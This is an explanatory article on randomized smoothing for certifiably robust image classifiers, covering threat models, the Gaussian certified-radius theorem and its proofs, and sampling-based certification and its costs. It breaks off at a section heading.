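# Randomized smoothing for probabilistically certified robustness

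## What is randomized smoothing, and what problem does it address?

Randomized smoothing is a technique for making a classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. In the usual example, an image classifier, the method makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result. The guarantee has a small stated chance of error, often 0.1%, because the method tests only a random sample of noisy copies.

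An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to a person but that a model gets wrong because somebody has searched for an alteration that confuses it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of adversarial examples to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimization problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the name. These alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, and randomized smoothing depends on that difference. A network can learn to tolerate random noise fairly easily, and smoothing converts this tolerance into protection against the worst case. The underlying problem remains open. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled six production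 vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) with subtly altered images, using basic attack techniques about a decade old.

### What counts as a small change

A guarantee against small changes needs a definition of "small". This definition is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting described in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, and lacks only the outcomes of any random draws made at test time.

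For size, researchers nearly always use a norm. To a classifier, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel), which run from 0 to 255 in the file and which most papers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is then a list of 150,528 changes, and a norm boils the list down to a single number:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, however large each change is. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm.) Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give a sticker in a car camera's field of view as an example of a small ℓ0 attack.
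- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A slight shift in lighting touches every pixel and can still be small in this norm.

The same alteration can be small in one norm and large in another. The table lists the sizes of four alterations to a 224 by 224 image on the 0-to-1 scale. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the first three to illustrate an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. The remaining entries are calculated.

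| Alteration | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 255 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values change by 25 steps | 100 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 values change by 8 steps | 1,000 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.031 |
| All 150,528 values change by 8 steps | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

Attack papers commonly use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or 8 steps out of 255. The last row fits within that limit, but its ℓ2 length is twelve times that of the row above it. So a proof that covers every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 1 does not cover a change of 8 steps to the whole picture. The standard version of randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise, gives its guarantee in ℓ2.

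Norms are also a rather crude measure of which changes people notice, and Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit a norm bound. Norms are appealing because they are precise enough to prove things about.

### Why testing against known attacks was not enough

The obvious way to evaluate a defence is to attack it. An evaluator runs the best available attack within the threat model on, say, a thousand test images and reports how many the classifier still gets right. Defences supported by this kind of evidence are called empirical defences, and they have a poor record.

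Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Using each paper's own threat model, they broke six completely and one partially. Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

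Part of the difficulty is that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A failed attack is weak evidence that none exists because, as Li (2023) observes in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, it may not have been powerful enough. Accuracy under a known attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

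One empirical defence, adversarial training, did hold up in the 2018 study. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, one such network kept 47% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, and the results did not contradict its inventors' claims. However, the test cannot rule out that a better attack would reduce that accuracy further, for example to 30%.

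A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the prediction stays the same under *every* perturbation below a stated size, including those that no existing attack would find. A defence that supplies such proofs is called a certified defence. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this bound holds however effective future attacks become. The accuracy under the best possible attack therefore lies between this bound and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far.

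Any certificate covers only the threat model it is defined for, and it shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing involves two classifiers, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The base classifier, f, is an ordinary model, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier, g, is what the user actually deploys. For an input x, it returns the class that f is most likely to predict after the addition of Gaussian noise:

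g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The expression N(0, σ²I) means that each value in the image receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user fixes σ, the noise level, in advance and keeps it the same for all inputs.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a stop sign and σ is 0.25, about 64 steps on the 255-step scale. A colour value of 0.60 might become 0.41 in the first noisy copy, 0.83 in the second and 0.66 in the third. The copies look very grainy. Across the whole 224 by 224 image, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, much larger than the perturbations that the method guards against. If f labels 930 of 1,000 such copies "stop sign", 50 "yield sign" and the remaining 20 something else, the smoothed classifier returns the most common label, "stop sign".

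Next, an attacker finds a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3 that makes f call the altered photograph a yield sign. This may well be possible, because smoothing leaves f itself unchanged. But g depends on the vote among noisy copies of the altered photograph, not on f's answer at the photograph itself. These copies form the same cloud as before, shifted by 0.3, which is slightly more than one standard deviation of the noise. The two clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. If 93% and 5% are the true probabilities for the top two classes, a perturbation of this length can at worst lower the stop sign's share to about 61% and raise the yield sign's to about 33%, so the stop sign still wins.

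The guaranteed lead shrinks as perturbations get longer, and in this example it reaches zero at a length of 0.39. That length is the certified radius R, and the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below R. The next section derives the formula for R, which needs only σ and the probabilities of the top two classes. In practice, the exact probabilities of a neural network under noise are unknown, so the procedure estimates them conservatively from samples and reports a somewhat smaller radius.

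Each input has its own certified radius, so researchers summarize a test set by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The stop sign would count towards certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but not at 0.5. An image that g misclassifies doesn't count at any radius, however stable the wrong prediction is.

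Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing would score 0.1%. Choosing the best noise level for each radius, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These results are impressive as proofs, but the protection is modest, since a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 4 steps in each of 1,000 of the image's 150,528 values. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best noise level for radius 0.5 was 0.25, and that smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered images right. For radius 3.0 the best level was 1.0, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

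### From a heuristic to a theorem

The voting method was introduced before the proof of its robustness. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) began by measuring how a network labels points near adversarial examples. They took a handwritten 0 from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and used a strong attack to make nine adversarial versions of it, one for each wrong digit. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each version, and the network still labelled most of those points 0. The adversarial examples apparently sat just across the boundary between classes, with correctly classified points nearly all around them.

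Cao and Gong therefore classified an input by majority vote over points drawn uniformly from a hypercube around it. Targeted versions of that strong attack had always succeeded against an ordinary network, but against this defence they succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong had no proof of robustness, however, and their tests suggest why one would be useful. When they let the attacker double the perturbation to push the image further past the boundary, the success rate on MNIST rose to as much as 64%.

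*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed a related idea a few months later, also without a certificate. The method adds noise inside the network, before each convolution layer, and averages the class scores over about ten passes instead of counting votes. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, the network kept 86% accuracy, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence. When noise was added only at test time, to a network trained without it, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack.

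Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first guarantee in 2018, under the name PixelDP, by adapting differential privacy. This is a formal standard that requires answers about a database to be random enough that altering one record barely changes their distribution. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. In the simplest version, the privacy property ensures that a permitted perturbation can change any class's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter, not the noise. The leading class's score can fall by that factor while a rival's rises by it, so the leader stays ahead if its score starts at more than e^(2ε) times the rival's. With ε = 0.5, that is a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Gaussian noise requires an extra additive term, but the reasoning is the same. On ImageNet, the method certified 60% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

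The privacy argument certified a much smaller radius than it could have. Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced it with an argument based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They worked out how far the distribution of votes must move before the top class can change, and compared that with how far a perturbation of a given length can move it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues gave the technique its present name and found the tight radius for Gaussian noise, which is the largest that can be proved from the probabilities of the top two classes alone. In the stop sign example, with the same network, noise and top-two probabilities (93% and 5%), the PixelDP argument certifies a radius of about 0.12, the Rényi argument about 0.32, and the tight one 0.39.

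Smoothing attracted attention because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture, whereas earlier certified defences depended on details such as the type of activation function and struggled with large networks. It was also the first certified defence to run on full-size ImageNet, and in 2019 it was still the only one.

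## Why does Gaussian noise give a guaranteed radius?

A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies of the input, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how much the vote can change. This limit depends only on the ratio of δ's length to σ, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives its exact value.

### The theorem

Suppose that, under noise, f predicts class c_A with probability p_A and predicts every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below

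R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64. The bracket is therefore the gap between the top class and the runner-up, in standard deviations. R is half that gap times σ. The gap is halved because one perturbation can lower the top class's probability and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

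With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shortens to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also valid with a thousand classes, because no other class can have a probability above 1 − p_A, where p_A is the probability of the top class. It does not account for how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The short form gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the runner-up class has only p_B = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. Raising p_A to 0.99 increases the short form's radius to about 1.16, so cutting f's error rate under noise tenfold slightly less than doubles the radius. The full formula can also certify a radius when p_A is below 0.5. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies about 0.26, while the short form certifies nothing because Φ⁻¹(0.4)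 is negative.

The theorem holds for any f, including a randomized one. It also holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, so the exact probabilities aren't needed. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns c_A almost everywhere.

### The worst classifier for a given shift

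The two-class case contains the main idea of the proof. Fix a perturbation δ. Let X be a random noisy copy of x, and let Y be a random noisy copy of x + δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer at x + δ if f labels Y as c_A with probability above one half. The proof assumes only that f labels X as c_A with probability p_A, so it must hold for every such classifier. It therefore considers the worst one, which labels Y as c_A with the lowest possible probability.

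Suppose an opponent designs f. The region labeled c_A must contain, say, 90% of the old cloud, and the opponent wants it to contain as little of the new cloud as possible. The best strategy is to start with the points where the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old cloud's is lowest, label them c_A, and continue in increasing order of that ratio until the region contains 90% of the old cloud.

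For Gaussian noise the price has a simple form. The ratio of the two densities at z is

exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product. Only this dot product varies with z, so the price depends on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ and on nothing else. Cheap points lie on the side away from the attack, and expensive points lie on the side towards it. The opponent's territory is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which is a half-space. In symbols, the worst-case classifier f* returns c_A when the distance of z from x along δ is at most σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the other class beyond that.

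It remains to show that no stranger shape could do more damage. The argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistics. Let S be the half-space and t the price at its boundary, so that points inside S cost at most t and points outside cost more. Now take any other f that labels at least as much of the old cloud c_A as S holds. Compared with S, this f has given up some points inside S and taken some points outside. On the new cloud, each point given up saves at most t times its old probability, and each point taken costs more than t times its old probability. Since f took at least as much old probability as it gave up, the exchange cannot lower its total on the new cloud. Written out, with all probabilities referring to the label c_A:

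P(f(Y) = c_A) − P(Y ∈ S) ≥ t × [P(f(X) = c_A) − P(X ∈ S)] ≥ 0.

So f* really is the worst case, and its probability on the new cloud is easy to compute. Measured along δ, the old cloud is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the new one has mean ‖δ‖ and the same standard deviation. The chance that Y falls behind the boundary is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This condition depends only on the length of δ, so the same radius holds in every direction, which completes the proof.

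Geometrically, the radius is the distance from x to the worst-case boundary. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this distance is 0.64. If the attacker moves the input 0.5 towards the boundary, the centre of the cloud is still 0.14 short of it, and c_A still gets about 61% of the vote under f*. If the attacker moves the input by 0.64, the centre is on the boundary and the vote is tied.

The calculation also explains why, in the stop sign example, noise with a typical length of 97 protected against perturbations of length only 0.39. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions unrelated to the attack. The
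perturbation should be compared with the noise's standard deviation along a single direction, which is only σ, or 0.25. This is also why the number of pixels does not appear in the formula, although its absence does not show how well smoothing works on large inputs.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from, given a cap on one kind of error. It applies here because a classifier that answers c_A on noisy copies of the original input and something else on noisy copies of the shifted input is in effect a test for telling the two noise distributions apart. When the shift is short compared with σ, even the best possible test does this poorly, so no neural network can do it well.

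### Adding the runner-up

With more than two classes, c_A only needs to be more probable than every other class at x + δ, even if it falls short of a majority. The proof therefore repeats the argument for a competing class c_B. Among classifiers that give c_B probability at most p_B under noise centered at x, it finds the one that gives c_B the highest probability under noise centered at x + δ. This classifier assigns c_B to the points where the second noise density is largest relative to the first. Those points form a half-space at the far end in the direction of δ, and its probability under the noise centered at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

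A shift of length ‖δ‖ therefore lowers the leader and raises the rival by at most ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations each. In the stop sign example, with a perturbation of 0.3 and σ = 0.25, each moves by at most 1.2. At worst, the stop sign falls from 1.48 to 0.28, which is the 61% given earlier, and the yield sign rises from −1.64 to −0.44, or 33%. The general formula gives the shift at which the two would meet in the worst case, when each has covered half of the gap between them.

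Both of these worst cases can happen in one classifier, which assigns c_A to the near half-space, c_B to the far one, and the remaining classes to the slab between them. The two half-spaces do not overlap as long as p_A + p_B is at most 1. This condition is not restrictive, because if the bounds add up to more than 1, replacing p_B with 1 − p_A satisfies it and gives a larger radius.

### A second proof, by way of slopes

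Two 2019 papers, one by Levine, Singla and Feizi and one by Salman and colleagues, contain a more general statement, which Cohen and colleagues credit in a footnote. Let h be any function that assigns each input a score between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, so moving x by a distance r changes the transformed score by at most r/σ.

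For Gaussian noise, the slope of ĥ in any direction is the average of h(x + ε) × Z, divided by σ, where Z is the noise in that direction measured in standard deviations. At a point where ĥ equals p, this average is largest when h is 1 where Z exceeds a cut-off and 0 elsewhere, which is again a half-space, with the cut-off chosen so that the mean of h(x + ε) is p. The steepest possible slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the chain rule gives Φ⁻¹(ĥ) a slope of at most 1/σ.

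To prove the theorem, let h be 1 where f predicts a given class c and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the probability of c under noise. A perturbation δ can lower the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise any other class's by at most the same amount. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the gap between its transformed score and the runner-up's. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

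This proof gives the same radius for a voting classifier, but it also applies to averaged scores such as a network's softmax outputs (the probabilities it assigns to each class), whereas the first proof as given concerns votes. It also limits how much a score can change between any two inputs, even when the predicted class stays the same, which is useful if a later decision depends on the score.

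It also ties smoothing to an older way of certifying networks. Brau and colleagues explain that if a network's list of class scores has a known Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2 × L gives a certified radius. (Smoothing has a 2 in place of the √2 because 1/σ limits each score separately, while L limits the whole list at once.) A useful L is hard to find for an ordinary trained network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little computation, but it usually overestimates L so much that the certified radius is tiny. Smoothing avoids this problem because averaging over Gaussian noise gives the transformed scores a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the underlying network.

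Transforming the probability by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius. The untransformed probability ĥ also has a Lipschitz constant, about 0.4/σ, which is the maximum of the slope above, reached at p = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, using that constant alone certifies a radius of 0.50 instead of 0.64 for a two-class vote of 0.9, and 0.61 instead of 1.16 for a vote of 0.99. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 0.63. The constant is too cautious near the extremes, where the probability can only change slowly, and Φ⁻¹ corrects for this by stretching the scale there by the right amount.

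### What "tight" means here

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius R is tight. For any perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B at x whose smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. The worst-case half-spaces from the first proof define such a classifier, f*. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.7 reduces the vote for c_A under f* to about 45%.

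So no proof that uses only the same two numbers can certify any perturbation outside the ball. The certified region is a ball because the noise is Gaussian, and other kinds of noise lead to other shapes.

A particular network may still be robust just outside R. The theorem only limits what can be proved from p_A and p_B, and its counterexample is a classifier built for one particular δ. How much robustness the certificate misses depends on the shape of f, and two simple cases show the extremes.

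The certified radius is exact for a two-class linear classifier, which splits the input space with a single flat boundary. Let D be the distance from x to that boundary. Gaussian noise centred at x always has more than half of its mass on x's side of the boundary, so the smoothed classifier g makes the same predictions as f. The probability of the top class is p_A = Φ(D/σ). Putting this into the formula gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, which is the true distance to the nearest input with a different label. The σ cancels because more noise lowers p_A by exactly enough to leave the radius unchanged. Smoothing therefore makes a linear classifier no more robust, which shows that adding noise is not enough by itself to improve robustness.

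At the other extreme, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single input variable and σ = 1. Suppose f answers "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54% of noisy copies land outside the interval, so g answers "yes" and the theorem certifies a radius of about 0.1. Moving x in either direction puts even more of the noisy copies outside the interval, so g answers "yes" at every input and its true radius is infinite. Changing the width of the interval can make the certified radius as small as we like, while the true radius stays infinite. The certificate is this small because f would also answer "yes" on about 54% of noisy copies if it had a flat boundary 0.1 away from x, and the theorem uses only this percentage. Some later methods therefore collect more information about f.

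### How much the earlier proofs gave away

The two earlier guarantees apply to the same smoothed classifier and use the same p_A and p_B. They differ only in how they bound the change in the vote.

For Gaussian noise, the privacy inequality behind the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues includes an additive term γ. With a privacy parameter β between 0 and 1, every class c satisfies

P(f(X) = c) ≤ e^β × P(f(Y) = c) + γ, with γ = 1.25 × exp(−σ²β² / (2‖δ‖²)),

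and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The leader therefore stays ahead if p_A > e^(2β) p_B + γ(1 + e^β). The certified radius is the longest δ that passes this test for the best choice of β. The inequality is a convenient estimate and not an exact account of how Gaussians overlap, so every use of it wastes something. The limit on β does further harm. Even a unanimous vote, with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, certifies only about 0.57σ under this bound, while the tight radius has no ceiling.

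The Rényi divergence, on which Li and colleagues based their bound, comes in a family of versions indexed by an order λ. Between two Gaussian clouds a distance ‖δ‖ apart it equals λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing both clouds through f cannot increase it, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The divergence between the votes that it takes to unseat the top class is

−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½ p_A^(1−λ) + ½ p_B^(1−λ))^(1/(1−λ)).

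Any δ whose divergence stays below this threshold, for some order λ, is safe. (Cohen and colleagues rederive the bound in an appendix but print the outer exponent as 1 − λ, which looks like a slip because the resulting radius would exceed the tight one.) This argument loses less, but it still compares the clouds using the divergence at only one order at a time. Some changes in the vote satisfy the limit on that divergence even though no classifier could produce them from two shifted Gaussians, and the bound has to cover those as well.

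The table gives the radii that the three formulas yield for two classes and σ = 0.5.

| p_A | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The Rényi bound gives a little over 80% of the tight radius in each row. The privacy bound starts at 30%, and this share falls as the vote becomes more decisive because the bound has nearly reached its maximum by 0.99. Replacing either bound with the tight one changes only the final formula and requires no new training or extra samples. When Cohen and colleagues applied all three to an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, the tight formula gave the highest certified accuracies.

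### Attacking beyond the radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how far the certified radius falls short of the true robust radius for a real network, which is neither a half-space nor the contrived interval above. Using a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, they certified a radius R for each image, allowing a 1% failure probability. For the images that the classifier labeled correctly and could certify, they then searched for a perturbation that would change its prediction. The search succeeded on 17% of these images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R.

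Each successful attack puts an upper bound on the true radius. The certified radius was therefore at least half the true radius for about half of the images, and at least two thirds of it for roughly one in six. Those are respectable figures for a bound that uses only the network's predictions on noisy inputs. They don't show how g behaves just outside R, since the smallest attack limit tested was 1.5R.

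The failed attacks are harder to interpret. The attack was a version of projected gradient descent, which moves the input in small steps that increase the classifier's error and pulls it back if it goes beyond the allowed distance. It took 20 steps and averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. The vote has no useful gradient, because a small change to a noisy copy usually doesn't change its label. The attack therefore increased the average loss of the base network's scores instead, which can rise while the correct class still leads the vote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat effective attacks on smoothing as outside the scope of their work. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often at both distances.

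Part of the remaining gap comes from how R was calculated, not from the theorem. The experiment used a conservative estimate of p_A from a finite sample, and the short form of the formula, which assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class. Both choices make R smaller than the radius that the exact probabilities would give.

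## How is the radius estimated from samples, and what does that cost?

Nobody knows how to compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their PREDICT procedure returns the smoothed classifier's class for an input, and their CERTIFY procedure returns a class and a radius. Either procedure can abstain.

### PREDICT

PREDICT takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, an input x, a number of samples n and a failure probability α.

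1. Add n independent draws of noise to x, run f on the n noisy copies, and count the votes for each class.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the chance that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as lopsided as this, in either direction. If that chance is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The test has to be two-sided because the procedure picks the leader after seeing the counts. PREDICT returns a wrong class only if that class leads by enough to pass the test, and a theorem by Hung and Fithian limits the probability of this to α. When only two classes get votes and α is 0.001, the leader needs 67 votes out of 100, 553 out of 1,000, or about 5,170 out of 10,000.

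On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples and 15 seconds with 10,000.

### CERTIFY

Computing a radius requires more than identifying the winning class. CERTIFY uses two separate batches of noisy copies. The usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

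1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies and take the class with the most votes as a guess at the top class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count only the votes for the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the guessed class's probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

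The second batch is necessary because choosing a class for its high count and then using the same count to estimate its probability would bias the estimate upwards. Suppose f returns each of two classes with probability one half, so that no positive radius is provable. Each class has up to a 0.1% chance of a count high enough to push its lower bound above one half. If CERTIFY picked the leader from the large batch, a high count for either class would produce a false certificate, with a total probability of up to 0.2%. Because CERTIFY fixes its guess beforehand, only a high count for the guessed class can produce one, so the probability is at most 0.1%.

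A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee. The wrong class usually has a probability below one half, so its lower bound is almost always below one half too, and CERTIFY abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that f tends to assign most noisy samples to one class, so 100 samples are enough for the guess.

CERTIFY uses the short form of the radius. Cohen and colleagues justify this by noting that votes that don't go to the top class usually go to a single runner-up. The short form also needs only one bound, so that bound can use the whole error allowance α.

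### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which dates from 1934. If the guessed class gets k of the n votes, the bound is the smallest probability p at which the chance of k or more votes is at least α. The bound exceeds the true probability only when the count is so high that, under the true probability, the chance of a count at least that high is below α. Such counts occur with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any n because it uses the exact binomial distribution.

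In the stop sign example, with σ = 0.25 and 930 votes out of 1,000, the bound is 0.902 and the radius is 0.32. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.93, the short form would give a radius of 0.37. The table shows how the radius, in units of σ, depends on the number of samples at three vote shares, with α = 0.001.

| Samples (n) | 70% of votes | 93% of votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
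| 1,000 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 1.46 | 3.81 |
| Exact probability | 0.52 | 1.48 | no limit |

The last column is a hard cap. When all n votes agree, the chance of such a result is pⁿ, so the bound is the p at which pⁿ = α, namely α^(1/n). No run of CERTIFY can therefore return a radius above

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The cap applies even to a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. It grows very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but by the formula that many samples give only 3.8σ, and 4σ takes about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

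Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. Since α^(1/n) equals exp(−ln(1/α)/n), reducing α a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001, lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.68σ, the same effect as discarding 40% of the samples. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet barely changed with α. Because α bounds the failure probability of each run separately, false certificates can still accumulate over many inputs.

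The cap explains an odd feature of published results, in which certified accuracy declines gently with the radius and then drops to zero. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it was 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0, because the cap was 0.95. Some of those images may well have had larger true radii. (The cap also exposes a slip in the ImageNet results. The summary table credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, whose cap is 1.9, while the full table correctly credits it to σ = 1.0.)

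### How an attacker can force abstention

CERTIFY's guarantee applies to g, the ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities. A deployed system must use PREDICT instead, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the difference. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can't change g's answer, but it may reduce the top class's probability to barely over one half and raise the runner-up's to barely under it. PREDICT will then abstain most of the time.

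If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and f is the worst-case half-space classifier, then R = 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.6 lowers the top class's share of the vote to about 53%. PREDICT then abstains more than 99% of the time with 100 samples, about 90% with 1,000, and less than 0.1% with 10,000. More samples shrink the vulnerable zone just inside the radius but never remove it. Even with 10,000 samples, a perturbation of length 0.63 makes PREDICT abstain about 94% of the time.

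To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. By the worst-case formula, the top class's share of the vote stays above a chosen value q for all perturbations shorter than σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In this example, requiring a 60% share reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51, and PREDICT with 1,000 samples would then abstain about 0.1% of the time. Users who need an answer, and not just a guarantee against a wrong one, should probably use this smaller radius.

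### The cost of 100,000 votes

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network. For this reason, they certified only 500 ImageNet images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 hours on that card.

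Certification is still slow on faster hardware, partly because networks have also grown. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard sampling on A100 data-centre GPUs takes 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, even a compact network took over eleven minutes per CIFAR-10 image.

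Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce this computation, but the reported speedups aren't directly comparable because the guarantees differ. Some methods keep CERTIFY's guarantee for each input, others guarantee only an average over inputs, and at least one drops the guarantee.

### Savings that keep the guarantee for each input

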